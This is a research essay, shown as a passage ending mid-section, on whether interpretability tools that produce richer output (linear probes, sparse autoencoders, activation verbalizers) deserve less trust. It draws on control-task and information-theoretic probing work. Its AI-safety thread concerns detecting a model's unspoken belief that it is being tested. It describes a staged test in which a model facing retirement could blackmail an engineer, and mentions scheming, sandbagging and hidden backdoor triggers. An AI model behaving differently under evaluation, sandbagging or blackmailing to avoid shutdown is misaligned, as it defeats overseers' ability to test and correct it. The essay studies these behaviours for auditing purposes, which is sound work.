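# Should Confidence in an Interpretability Method Fall as Its Expressiveness Rises?

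## What does it mean to trust a more expressive method less?

Interpretability is the effort to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do by examining their internals as well as their outputs. A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Activations carry information the model has computed so far about the text and about what should come next, but people can't read them directly. A readout method is any tool that turns activations into a statement a person can use.

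Interpretability tools have grown much more powerful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the heyday of the probe, the simplest of these tools, to 2016–2019. Sparse autoencoders reached models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Around the same time, researchers began feeding activations to a second language model, which describes them in plain English. A description is far richer than a probe's score, and the dispute is over whether that richness is itself a reason to believe it less.

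We can compare the tools by using each one to check whether a model believes it is being tested. This matters to auditors because a safety test is only informative if the model acts as it would in ordinary use. "Believes" here means that the model has an internal state that tracks whether the situation is a test and that may change what the model does. Sometimes a model writes down its suspicion, but the case is harder when it has the suspicion without writing it down.

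### Three ways to read an activation

A linear probe turns an activation h into a single score by multiplying each entry by a learned weight, adding up the results and adding a constant: score = w·h + b. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples so that "yes" cases score high and "no" cases score low. This works to the extent that models store concepts as directions in activation space, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that they do.

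For the question about testing, the labelled examples are prompts. The training sets in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) include 203 direct questions about whether the model knows it is being evaluated. Another 280 items are questions about whether a given prompt, such as a request for a lecture on the critical path method, more likely comes from testing or deployment. The auditor gets a score, say 0.83, and a threshold that turns it into yes or no. Such scores carry a signal. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), every model had a layer at which a linear probe separated evaluation from deployment with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random evaluation case above a random deployment case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

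A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the same activation into a short list of directions, each with an amount. It is a small network with a single hidden layer, many times wider than the activation. It is trained, without labels, to rebuild the activation from that layer while keeping nearly all of the hidden units at zero. The result is a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, plus a weighted sum for each activation, h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, in which only a few of the many thousands of amounts f differ from zero. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) calls a hidden unit a "latent"; "feature" is the more common name for the unit or its direction.

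Features come out of training without names, so a person or a language model has to label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. To find out whether the model believes it is being tested, an auditor would scan the list of active features for a label such as "exam questions" or "artificial scenarios". The dictionary may not contain such a feature.

A verbalizer is a language model that takes in an activation and writes text about it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) traces the idea to Patchscopes and SelfIE, two 2024 methods that insert activations into an ordinary model, and to LatentQA, which trains a model for the task. An activation oracle (AO) receives a question along with the activation, such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives no question. In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built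 at the AI company Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026), the activation goes into a fixed prompt, in a slot where a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes four or five snippets about it. A second model, the reconstructor, then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The two models train together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

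Their example for the question about testing is a staged scenario in which Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that Kyle is having an affair. The scenario tests whether the model blackmails him. In the transcript they show, it does not, and its written reasoning never mentions a test. However, the NLA's text for the activations includes the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Unlike a score of 0.83, this text supplies a reason as well as a verdict, and nobody had to think of asking whether the model suspected a test.

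### What counts as expressive

Expressiveness covers three properties that can vary independently. The first is the set of functions a readout can fit, meaning how complicated a rule it can learn for mapping an activation to an answer. The second is the range of its outputs. The third is the knowledge built into it, either by its own training or by the people who set it up.

| Method | Functions it can fit | Range of outputs | Knowledge it brings |
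|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One weighted sum | One score | Its labelled examples |
| Large nonlinear probe | Very complicated rules | One score | Its labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Thousands of weighted sums, each with a cut-off | A weighted list from a fixed dictionary | Patterns in unlabelled activations, plus whatever the labeller knows |
| Activation oracle | Whatever a language model can compute | Free text in reply to a question | A language model's whole training, plus hints in the question |
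| Natural language autoencoder | Whatever a language model can compute | Free text, up to about 500 tokens | A language model's whole training |

A more expressive method has more possible outputs. A yes-or-no probe has two, while an SAE with 16,000 features, of which 50 are active at once, can return about 10^146 different lists of active features, even ignoring how strongly each one is active. A text of 500 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^2500 possibilities, nearly all of them gibberish. Having more possible outputs gives a method more ways to be wrong, but also makes it less likely to be right by luck. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, but it would almost never produce a stranger's name.

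Prior knowledge complicates this because it makes correct guesses more likely. The verbalizer in an NLA starts as a copy of the model it reads, and it can fill in a likely continuation or a typical detail whether or not the activation contains it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) cites evidence that verbalizations can reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge.

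Replacing a linear probe with a large nonlinear one changes only the first of the three properties, computing power. The output is still one score and the labels are the same. A verbalizer differs from a probe in all three, so if it invents more than a probe does, that result alone is not enough to determine whether the cause is computing power, free text or background knowledge. The remedies for these would be quite different. An SAE falls between a probe and a verbalizer. Its arithmetic is simple, but whoever names its features draws on a good deal of outside knowledge.

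### Being wrong and leaving things out

Faithfulness is the degree to which a readout's statement is true of the target model's internal state and comes from that state. Coverage is the share of what the model represents that the readout could report. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) criticize existing verbalizers on both counts, because their descriptions can be hallucinated or incomplete.

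Lek and colleagues give an example of unfaithful text. The source passage explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA for the model Qwen correctly conveyed that the passage was giving someone's real name, but it produced three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of them end in "-ell", like the true name, so perhaps the NLA recovered part of it. This is confabulation, a specific claim that the source text or the activation does not support. It happens often enough in today's NLAs that nobody who works with them disputes the problem.

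Checking explanations against the source text is the practical way to catch such errors, but it does not quite measure faithfulness. A verbalizer that accurately described a model's misreading of a passage would fail the check, while one that recovered the passage perfectly but conveyed nothing about how the model interpreted it would pass. Lek and colleagues state that their scores measure support in the source, not how well an explanation describes the model's internal computation.

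Unfaithful answers tend to produce false positives, where a method reports a property that is absent, while gaps in coverage produce false negatives, where it misses one that is present. Both kinds of error occurred when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. This flagged two of 50 ordinary sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, both of which were about designing evaluations. The verbalizer had probably detected something real about evaluations in the activations. The mistake was to infer from this that the model thought it was being evaluated.

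On the blackmail test, the NLA erred in the other direction, flagging a smaller share of transcripts than the share in which Opus 4.6 wrote down its suspicion. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But the NLA's explanations did not mention the suspicion even right beside the passages where the model wrote it down.

Every tool in the table has gaps of this kind. A probe covers only the property it was built for. An SAE is limited to the features in its dictionary, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe its gaps as unpredictable. Linear tools may miss information that a model stores in a nonlinear form. Verbalizers have much wider coverage in principle, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some things may be impossible to verbalize. For instance, a model with an implanted backdoor might be unable to describe its own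 trigger even when other techniques can detect it.

### Trust inversely proportional to complexity

The main example in the case for distrust is the NLA, which is itself a black box about as large as the model it is meant to explain. It takes a lot of compute to train and run, and its output can include fabricated details, such as invented names. A probe can't make that kind of error because it doesn't generate text. Errors can also enter at many points in an NLA's construction, from the machine-written summaries used to start its training to the choice of which layer to read. The proposed rule of thumb is to use a simple tool where one is enough and a complex one where it isn't, and to trust the result roughly in inverse proportion to the tool's complexity.

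The rule needs a substantial qualification, because trust should strictly depend on validation, meaning how a tool's answers have compared with known truth. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an extremely complicated program, but biologists rely on it because they can compare its predictions with shapes measured in the laboratory. Interpretability researchers have no known answers to check against for their most serious questions, such as whether a model is secretly scheming against its developers. For those questions, a method's complexity is a stand-in for its unknown error rate.

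Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw a related contrast about their own method. A verbalizer could go beyond the activation, draw its own inferences and describe structure that is not there, whereas probes and SAEs "presumably have less capacity to hallucinate information not present in the activations". They infer this from how the tools are built and report no measurement to support it.

One objection to trusting expressive methods less is that this judges the complexity of the tool, when falsifiability is a property of the claim. Even a very simple tool can support a claim that is false or that nobody can test. One example comes from a small transformer that predicts text one character at a time. Each attention head in a transformer has two parts that a researcher can read directly from the weights. The QK circuit determines which earlier characters the head draws on, and the OV circuit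 determines how those characters change the prediction. In the OV circuit, a quotation mark strongly raised the score of another quotation mark, and an opening parenthesis raised the score of a closing one. The researcher concluded that the model had learned the grammar of quotations and brackets.

A few test sentences showed that both interpretations were wrong. Attention went to characters that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (a copying pattern known as induction) and to the latest bracket, regardless of how deeply the brackets were nested. Both errors came from a method that could hardly have been more transparent. We can't tell from one anecdote how often simple readings fail. The checks also consisted only of observing attention on hand-written sentences, so a stronger test might refute the corrected account too.

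Probes for test awareness make the same point with better evidence. Benchmark questions tend to have a recognizable layout, and a probe trained to tell tests from ordinary use can learn the layout instead. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined this by rewriting the format of prompts, and concluded that probe-based monitoring can create false confidence about what a model knows of its situation. The study covers only linear probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the mistake is easy to make and hard to notice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* includes a control with a random probe, which shows that the separation is more than a generic property of activations but doesn't rule out a difference in layout. In such a case, the probe's measurement may be accurate while the interpretation "the model thinks it is being tested" is false, and limiting the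 probe's capacity doesn't prevent that misinterpretation.

The reply also works in the other direction, since a complex tool can produce a claim that is open to testing. Nobody can observe whether Opus 4.6 believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked out what should happen if the NLA's text does track that belief:

- References to testing should be more common on evaluation transcripts than in real use.
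- They should increase when the researchers push the model's activations in a direction associated with being tested, and decrease when they push the opposite way.
- They should decrease when a rewrite makes the evaluation prompts more realistic.

The results went in the predicted direction each time, although several of the differences from the realism rewrites were within noise. They establish only a direction, so if the NLA flags 20% of transcripts, it does not follow that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

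This emphasis on testing fits a wider shift in the field. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems where it can measure progress empirically. Barez and colleagues point to recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

This reply is weaker in the hardest cases. Claims about scheming or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) may yield no prediction that anyone can check, so complexity has to stand in for validation. The two positions are therefore closer than they first seem: both put validation first, but they disagree about how many important claims can't be tested. The experiments on test awareness suggest that there are fewer than one might fear, since a belief nobody can observe still led to three separate tests. However,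 passing those tests is far from enough to establish an error rate.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Expressive methods deserve less trust" can mean that expressive methods currently make more errors. Testing this requires applying different tools to the same question about the same activations. Their headline figures can't be compared directly. A probe's AUROC measures how well it ranks pairs of cases, while a confabulation rate measures the share of a text's claims that lack support, and neither can be converted into the other.

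It can also mean that expressive methods must make more errors, however well people build them, though there is evidence against this strict claim. The argument for it is that an activation contains only so much information about the text and the model's state, so a readout able to write in more detail than the activation determines has to get the rest from somewhere else. But free text doesn't require a tool to be specific. The verbalizer that produced "Kristopher Ellis" could have written "a personal name" and stopped, so the fault may lie in training that rewards guessing a specific detail over leaving it out. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased as their NLAs got better at rebuilding activations, and they say it remains open whether the two must go together. Their variant, Flow-NLA, also writes free text, but a different training signal limited the growth in confabulation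 while keeping substantial gains in useful information.

Finally, it can mean that auditors should discount a finding because an expressive method produced it. This does not follow from either of the other claims. An auditor who knows a verbalizer's false-positive rate on the question at hand should use that rate, and discounting further because the tool is a language model would count the same fault twice. If nobody has measured the errors that matter, though, the discount could be sensible even if expressive methods need not err more. Auditors are usually somewhere between these situations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check their NLA's claims about the input text, but they caution that the resulting error figures do not extend to its claims about the model's thinking. An auditor who discounts for expressiveness is in effect assuming that a verbalizer's accuracy on claims people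 can check is a worse guide to its accuracy on claims they cannot check than a probe's would be.

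## What do control tasks show about a probe's result?

Suppose a probe predicts the correct part of speech for 97% of the words in a text from a language model's activations. Two explanations fit this result equally well. The more obvious one is that the model has computed each word's part of speech and encoded it in its activations. The other is that the activations encode only which word the model is processing, and the probe learned the parts of speech from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, including that "table" is usually a noun.

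In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) stated that if an activation preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe can learn anything from it, given enough labelled examples. This is an early version of the claim that expressive methods deserve less trust. They also introduced a way to measure how much this problem affects a given probe.

### A task the model cannot have prepared for

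The experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take a word's context into account. The text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word carries one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Alongside the real task, Hewitt and Liang built a control task as follows:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags coming up more often.
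2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws "preposition", then "dog" is a preposition everywhere.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels, and measure its accuracy on new sentences.

ELMo's training was over before anyone drew the labels, so its activations can't contain them. The probe can succeed only by working out from the activation which word it is looking at and then remembering that word's label. For words that never came up in training, it has to guess. Selectivity is the gap between the two tasks:

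selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can combine parts of the activation in ways that a weighted sum can't. Its selectivity is 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points. It scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real grammar and 21.6 points higher on nonsense, so the two probes would look interchangeable to anyone who read only the first column.

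The control task measures how well a probe could do by memorizing words. A probe with that ability might still rely on real grammatical information when it is there, so we can't conclude that memorization accounts for 92.8 of the 97.3 points. Low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe relied on grammatical information or memorized words.

The linear probe also got a rather high 71.2% of the random labels right, so a probe limited to weighted sums can still learn a lot by itself. It has one weight for each pairing of ELMo's 1,024 numbers with the 45 tags, about 46,000 in all. The MLP with 10 hidden units has only about 10,700 weights, yet it memorized more of the random labels, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can learn by itself. The usual precaution is dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it lowered the selectivity of a probe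 with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, where the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that it detected the final -s and the word's status as a name separately, then combined them itself, which the linear probe is less able to do. If they are right, the MLP's extra power created a small false finding. The linear probe was worse at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases such as "rental equipment".

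The simple probe was less accurate than the MLP on a harder task, which was to find the word that a given word depends on in the sentence's grammatical structure. The simple probe was right 89.0% of the time and the MLP 92.3%, but the MLP scored 93.0% on the control version, for a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang take the gain in accuracy as a sign that the simple probe cannot extract some of the information about sentence structure. They accept that a researcher might choose an MLP to get at it, so they did not recommend always using the weakest probe.

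### How selectivity can reverse a comparison of layers

Researchers often use probes to find where in a model a property is strongest. Several groups had found that ELMo's first layer gave better part-of-speech accuracy than its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which reached 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. A network with random weights on top of ELMo's basic word vectors reached 96.3%, only slightly below the second layer.

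Ranking them by selectivity changes the order, with the second layer at 31.4, the first at 26.0 and the untrained network at 20.6. The probe predicted 71.2% of the random labels correctly from the first layer but only 65.2% from the second, which suggests that words are easier to identify from the first layer. Identifying the word would help with real tags too, because most words have one usual part of speech. A probe on the second layer can rely less on word identity, so more of its 96.6% accuracy presumably comes from information ELMo derived from context.

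Hewitt and Liang present this as an alternative explanation and do not claim that the second layer holds more grammar. Their caution is justified, since a layer's selectivity could rise only because words are harder to identify from it, even if it holds no more grammar. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, which became the basis of a more serious objection.

### Random labels do not isolate the probe

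Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested a probe that has no separate classifier. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and had it predict a symbol standing for the tag. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors in front of the text, which acts as a learned instruction. They compared this prompting probe with an MLP and a linear probe on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

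| Probe | Trained: real tags | Trained: random labels | Selectivity | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Prompting ranks worst of these probes on selectivity, but it looks best on the network with random weights. An untrained network has learned no grammar, so a good probe should find none in it. The prompting probe did only slightly better on that network than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), while the MLP got nearly half the tags right.

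Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can solve a control task. All three probes were less accurate on random labels when the network's weights were random, and the prompting probe's accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. If the assumption were correct, accuracy should have stayed about the same. The trained network was therefore contributing to the probes' accuracy, most likely by clearly distinguishing one word from another. So the 74.48% depends on both the probe and the network, and subtracting it from 94.28% removes some of the network's contribution along with the probe's.

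This is a sound objection to treating selectivity as a property of the probe. Hewitt and Liang partly anticipated it when they compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill. But the evidence that the prompting probe is selective is weaker than it looks. That probe computes with GPT-2's own layers, so randomizing GPT-2's weights destroys both the probe and the representations it reads, whereas an MLP probe has its own weights, which the same test leaves intact. Li and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that noise in a random network may stop the prefix from learning the task. Neither baseline cleanly separates the probe from the model when the probe is itself a language model, which is one reason researchers check verbalizers against a model that sees only the text.

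### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. This is the opposite of the claim that expressive methods deserve less trust.

Their starting point is a definition. If probing is meant to find out how much information an activation holds about a label, the natural measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

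I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe q puts a ceiling on it. The probe's average loss, written H_q(T | R), equals the true remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for the probe's own errors:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The penalty, called the KL divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true probabilities p, and it is never negative. It follows that

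I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

For English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT, a language model from Google, left 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag. If a weaker probe had left 0.50 bits, the estimate would drop to 3.11 bits, even though the activations would hold the same information. Better probes bring the estimate closer to the true value and can't push it above that value, at least with enough test data to measure the loss accurately.

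Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. The best solution to it is a lookup table that returns the label each word had in training, so researchers who maximize selectivity choose probes that are bad at memorizing. But knowing a language involves memorization, because vocabulary has to be memorized. Pimentel and colleagues see the errors on words like "Systems" as a reason to use a better probe, since the more accurate probe makes fewer errors overall.

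The argument about information is correct, but it also creates a problem for defenders of probing. BERT almost certainly gives every sentence distinct activations, so the sentence could in principle be reconstructed from them. Processing therefore loses no information about the tags, and it can't add any, so the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network that kept its inputs distinct. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that a perfect probe would give insight into the language but none into the model. They recommend studying how easy the information is to extract, but admit that they have no definition of this ease.

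They measured how far real probes fall short of a perfect one by comparing BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT should never score lower, since its activations also identify the word. But for part-of-speech tags it scored lower in six of eleven languages, and its largest gain was under 9%, so even the best of 50 trained probes had not extracted all the information in BERT's activations.

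The argument matters for an auditor who wants to know whether a model believes it is being tested. An activation that preserves the prompt contains everything needed to recognize the prompt as a benchmark question. A sufficiently powerful probe could use that information to classify the prompt correctly even if the model had not recognized it as a benchmark question. A measure of the total information in the activation therefore can't show whether the model has recognized it.

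Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, came to the defense of control tasks by rearranging the same equations:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A probe's loss can be low because the activation holds a lot of information or because the probe fits the task well, so they conclude that these are distinct explanations of high accuracy. This doesn't really answer Pimentel and colleagues, who could accept the equation and reply that even a perfectly fitted probe extracts only information the activation already holds.

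Zhu and Rudzicz also show that, as measures of information, random labels and the comparison with a context-free vector have nearly the same error, but their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This assumption fails because each word determines its label once the labels are drawn, and the activation reveals the word, a problem later exposed with the prompting probe. In Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments, which covered more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Those correlations are weak by ordinary standards, but Zhu and Rudzicz describe the agreement as high because measuring a single criterion by accuracy and by loss gave correlations just as low.

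### Paying for a probe's complexity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract information. They allow powerful probes but penalize their complexity.

Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe can predict the labels from the activations, she can send the probe and then correct only its mistakes, but a complicated probe takes many bits to send. The description length is the total number of bits she sends, and there are two ways to calculate it.

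The variational code counts the probe's cost directly:

description length = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(y | x)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, where α is a distribution over its weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance and β is the distribution after training. This number grows as the task determines the weights more precisely and moves them further from α. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels y given the activations x and the probe, averaged over β.

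In the online code, Alice sends Bob 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and both train the same probe on them, so she never has to send the probe itself. She uses that probe to compress the next portion, they train again on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the probe learns it early and the remaining portions take few bits to send.

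Voita and Titov applied this to the part-of-speech experiment with ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Encoding the labels without the activations would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors, no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
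| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

Description length's advantage over accuracy is clearest at layer 0. The probe was more accurate on random labels than on real grammatical ones, which wrongly suggests that the random labels are better encoded. Description length ranks the two tasks correctly, since the random labels took 267 kilobits and the real ones 163. Across ten probe sizes at this layer, accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly in eight cases and description length in none. The online code gave slightly larger totals but the same pattern.

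Description length changes the ranking of ELMo's layers again. Layer 1 needs 85 kilobits for the real tags and layer 2 needs 103, so layer 1 is better by this measure, whereas selectivity favors layer 2. But if we subtract the length for the real tags from the length for the random tags, much as selectivity subtracts accuracies, layer 2 is better by 509 kilobits to 385, in agreement with selectivity. The rankings differ only in whether the control result is subtracted. Since nobody knows which layer really represents parts of speech better, the experiment can't settle which procedure is right.

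Description length suggests a more precise way to distrust expressive methods, which is to penalize a probe for the complexity it uses rather than the maximum it could use. Training with the variational code removes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, it cut the probe's two 1,000-unit stages to 55 and 35 units for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random labels. By this standard, a large probe that finds a simple rule deserves about as much trust as a small probe that finds the same rule.

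The measure has no natural cutoff, though, for deciding that a model "represents" parts of speech. On a larger collection of text, the real tags took 209 kilobits with ELMo's first layer and 273 with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. The trained model did better, but the random one needed only about 30% more bits.

### A map that can find any algorithm in any network

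A probe tests whether information is present, but the model may never use that information. Many researchers therefore turned to interventions, in which they change part of an activation and check whether the output changes as a theory of the model predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions have the same problem with expressiveness, in an even more extreme form.

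One of their examples is a prompt that introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi give a mango to someone, which the model should complete with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a network works this way, researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. A few coordinates are supposed to hold the algorithm's record of whether the giver was named first or second. The researchers replace those coordinates with their values from a different prompt, convert the result back into an ordinary activation and let the network finish. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change whenever the algorithm's would. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

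Researchers normally restrict the map to a linear function, in effect a rotation. Sutter and colleagues instead used a reversible neural network as the map and tested it on Pythia, a family of small language models. This map reached 100% accuracy even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task, at every size they tried from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A linear map came near 100% only on the fully trained model.

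They also prove a theorem: with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, given five assumptions.

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
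- The network solves the task.

The last assumption excludes networks with random weights from the theorem, so the claim about them rests on the experiments. The proof relies heavily on the second assumption. If an activation identifies its input, the map can in effect identify the prompt, compute the algorithm's answer and select an activation that makes the network give that answer, which means the algorithm is running inside the map. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

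The formal result is about alignment maps, which are reversible and which researchers test by intervention, so it doesn't apply to the tools an auditor would use to read an activation. A very similar argument, which Hewitt and Liang started from, applies to large nonlinear probes. It doesn't carry over to linear probes or to sparse autoencoders, whose features are weighted sums with a cutoff, although those features have a random-network problem of their own. A verbalizer has enough computing power to invent an algorithm the model doesn't use. However, nobody trains a new verbalizer from scratch for each claim, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained a map for each algorithm. The theorem therefore gives a reason to worry about verbalizers but doesn't establish that they fail.

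Limiting the map to linear functions would prevent the trivial result, but the only reason to do so is a prior belief that the model stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity without that belief. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned some of the task.

The powerful map passed an ordinary test on new prompts with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when the test prompts contained names that had not appeared in training. The usual practice of holding back some of the data was therefore not enough to reveal this failure. Testing with unfamiliar names is a good check for memorization, but it wouldn't detect a probe that had learned a general rule for itself, such as how to recognize a benchmark question, because such a rule also works on new examples.

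### Controls for a particular shortcut

The survey by Barez and colleagues shows how much of this has become standard advice. They recommend reporting a control-task baseline, using the least expressive probe unless there is a reason for a stronger one, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. They also want researchers to test whether the model uses what the probe found. One way is amnesic probing, which deletes the probe's direction w from an activation h and then looks for a change in the model's behavior:

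h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If deleting a direction changes the model's behavior, the model probably depended on that direction, unless the deletion also damaged something else. If behavior doesn't change, the model may store the same information elsewhere.

High probe accuracy for a property is a poor guide to how much a model's performance will suffer when the parts most important for that property are removed. Li and colleagues studied five linguistic properties in GPT-2, and their prompting probe read part of speech most accurately. But when they removed the attention heads that mattered most for each property, removing the heads for named entities harmed GPT-2's ability to predict text the most.

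Researchers have also adapted control tasks to suit the question. Random labels for words make sense when the probe might be memorizing words, but a probe can take other shortcuts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced one of these in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had models reason step by step in writing and took the activation at each token of the reasoning. They then inserted each activation into a second run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. A linear probe had to predict the label from the activation alone. Its average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

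The possible shortcut is position. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating how far along the model was. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to measure this:

- The origin control gives every activation at a given position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by working out the position. It is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words.
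- The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, and nothing else about the labels is real.

| Model | Real probe (AUROC) | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

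These selectivities are differences in AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, so a perfect probe whose control did no better than guessing would have a selectivity of 0.5. They can't be compared with the 26 points of ELMo's linear probe. The within-position figure is more informative because that control reproduces the exact advantage a probe could get from position. That advantage is only 0.03 to 0.05 above guessing, and the real probe beat the control in all 50 combinations of model and task, though sometimes by a tiny margin. On questions about causal judgement, the probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.524 and a within-position selectivity of 0.042, and it did slightly worse than the origin control.

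The control accounts for position but not for other shortcuts. Shuffling breaks the link between a label and its question, so a probe that detected only how easy a question was would also beat the control. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on questions it had not seen in training, so it could not succeed by memorizing particular questions, but it could still pick up signs of difficulty.

A similar design would suit probes for test awareness, where the known shortcut is the prompt's layout. An auditor could shuffle the "test" and "ordinary use" labels among prompts with the same layout and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. If the original probe had learned only to recognize layouts, its selectivity would be about zero.

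## Do larger probes make more mistakes than linear ones?

Even a linear probe can learn the wrong thing. A probe for test awareness can pick up a prompt's layout, and a lie detector can pick up a topic, tone or position in the text that the training examples labelled "lie" happen to share. The best recent evidence on this comes from lie detection, because several groups have built probes for it and others have tried to make them fail.

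### What linear lie detectors respond to

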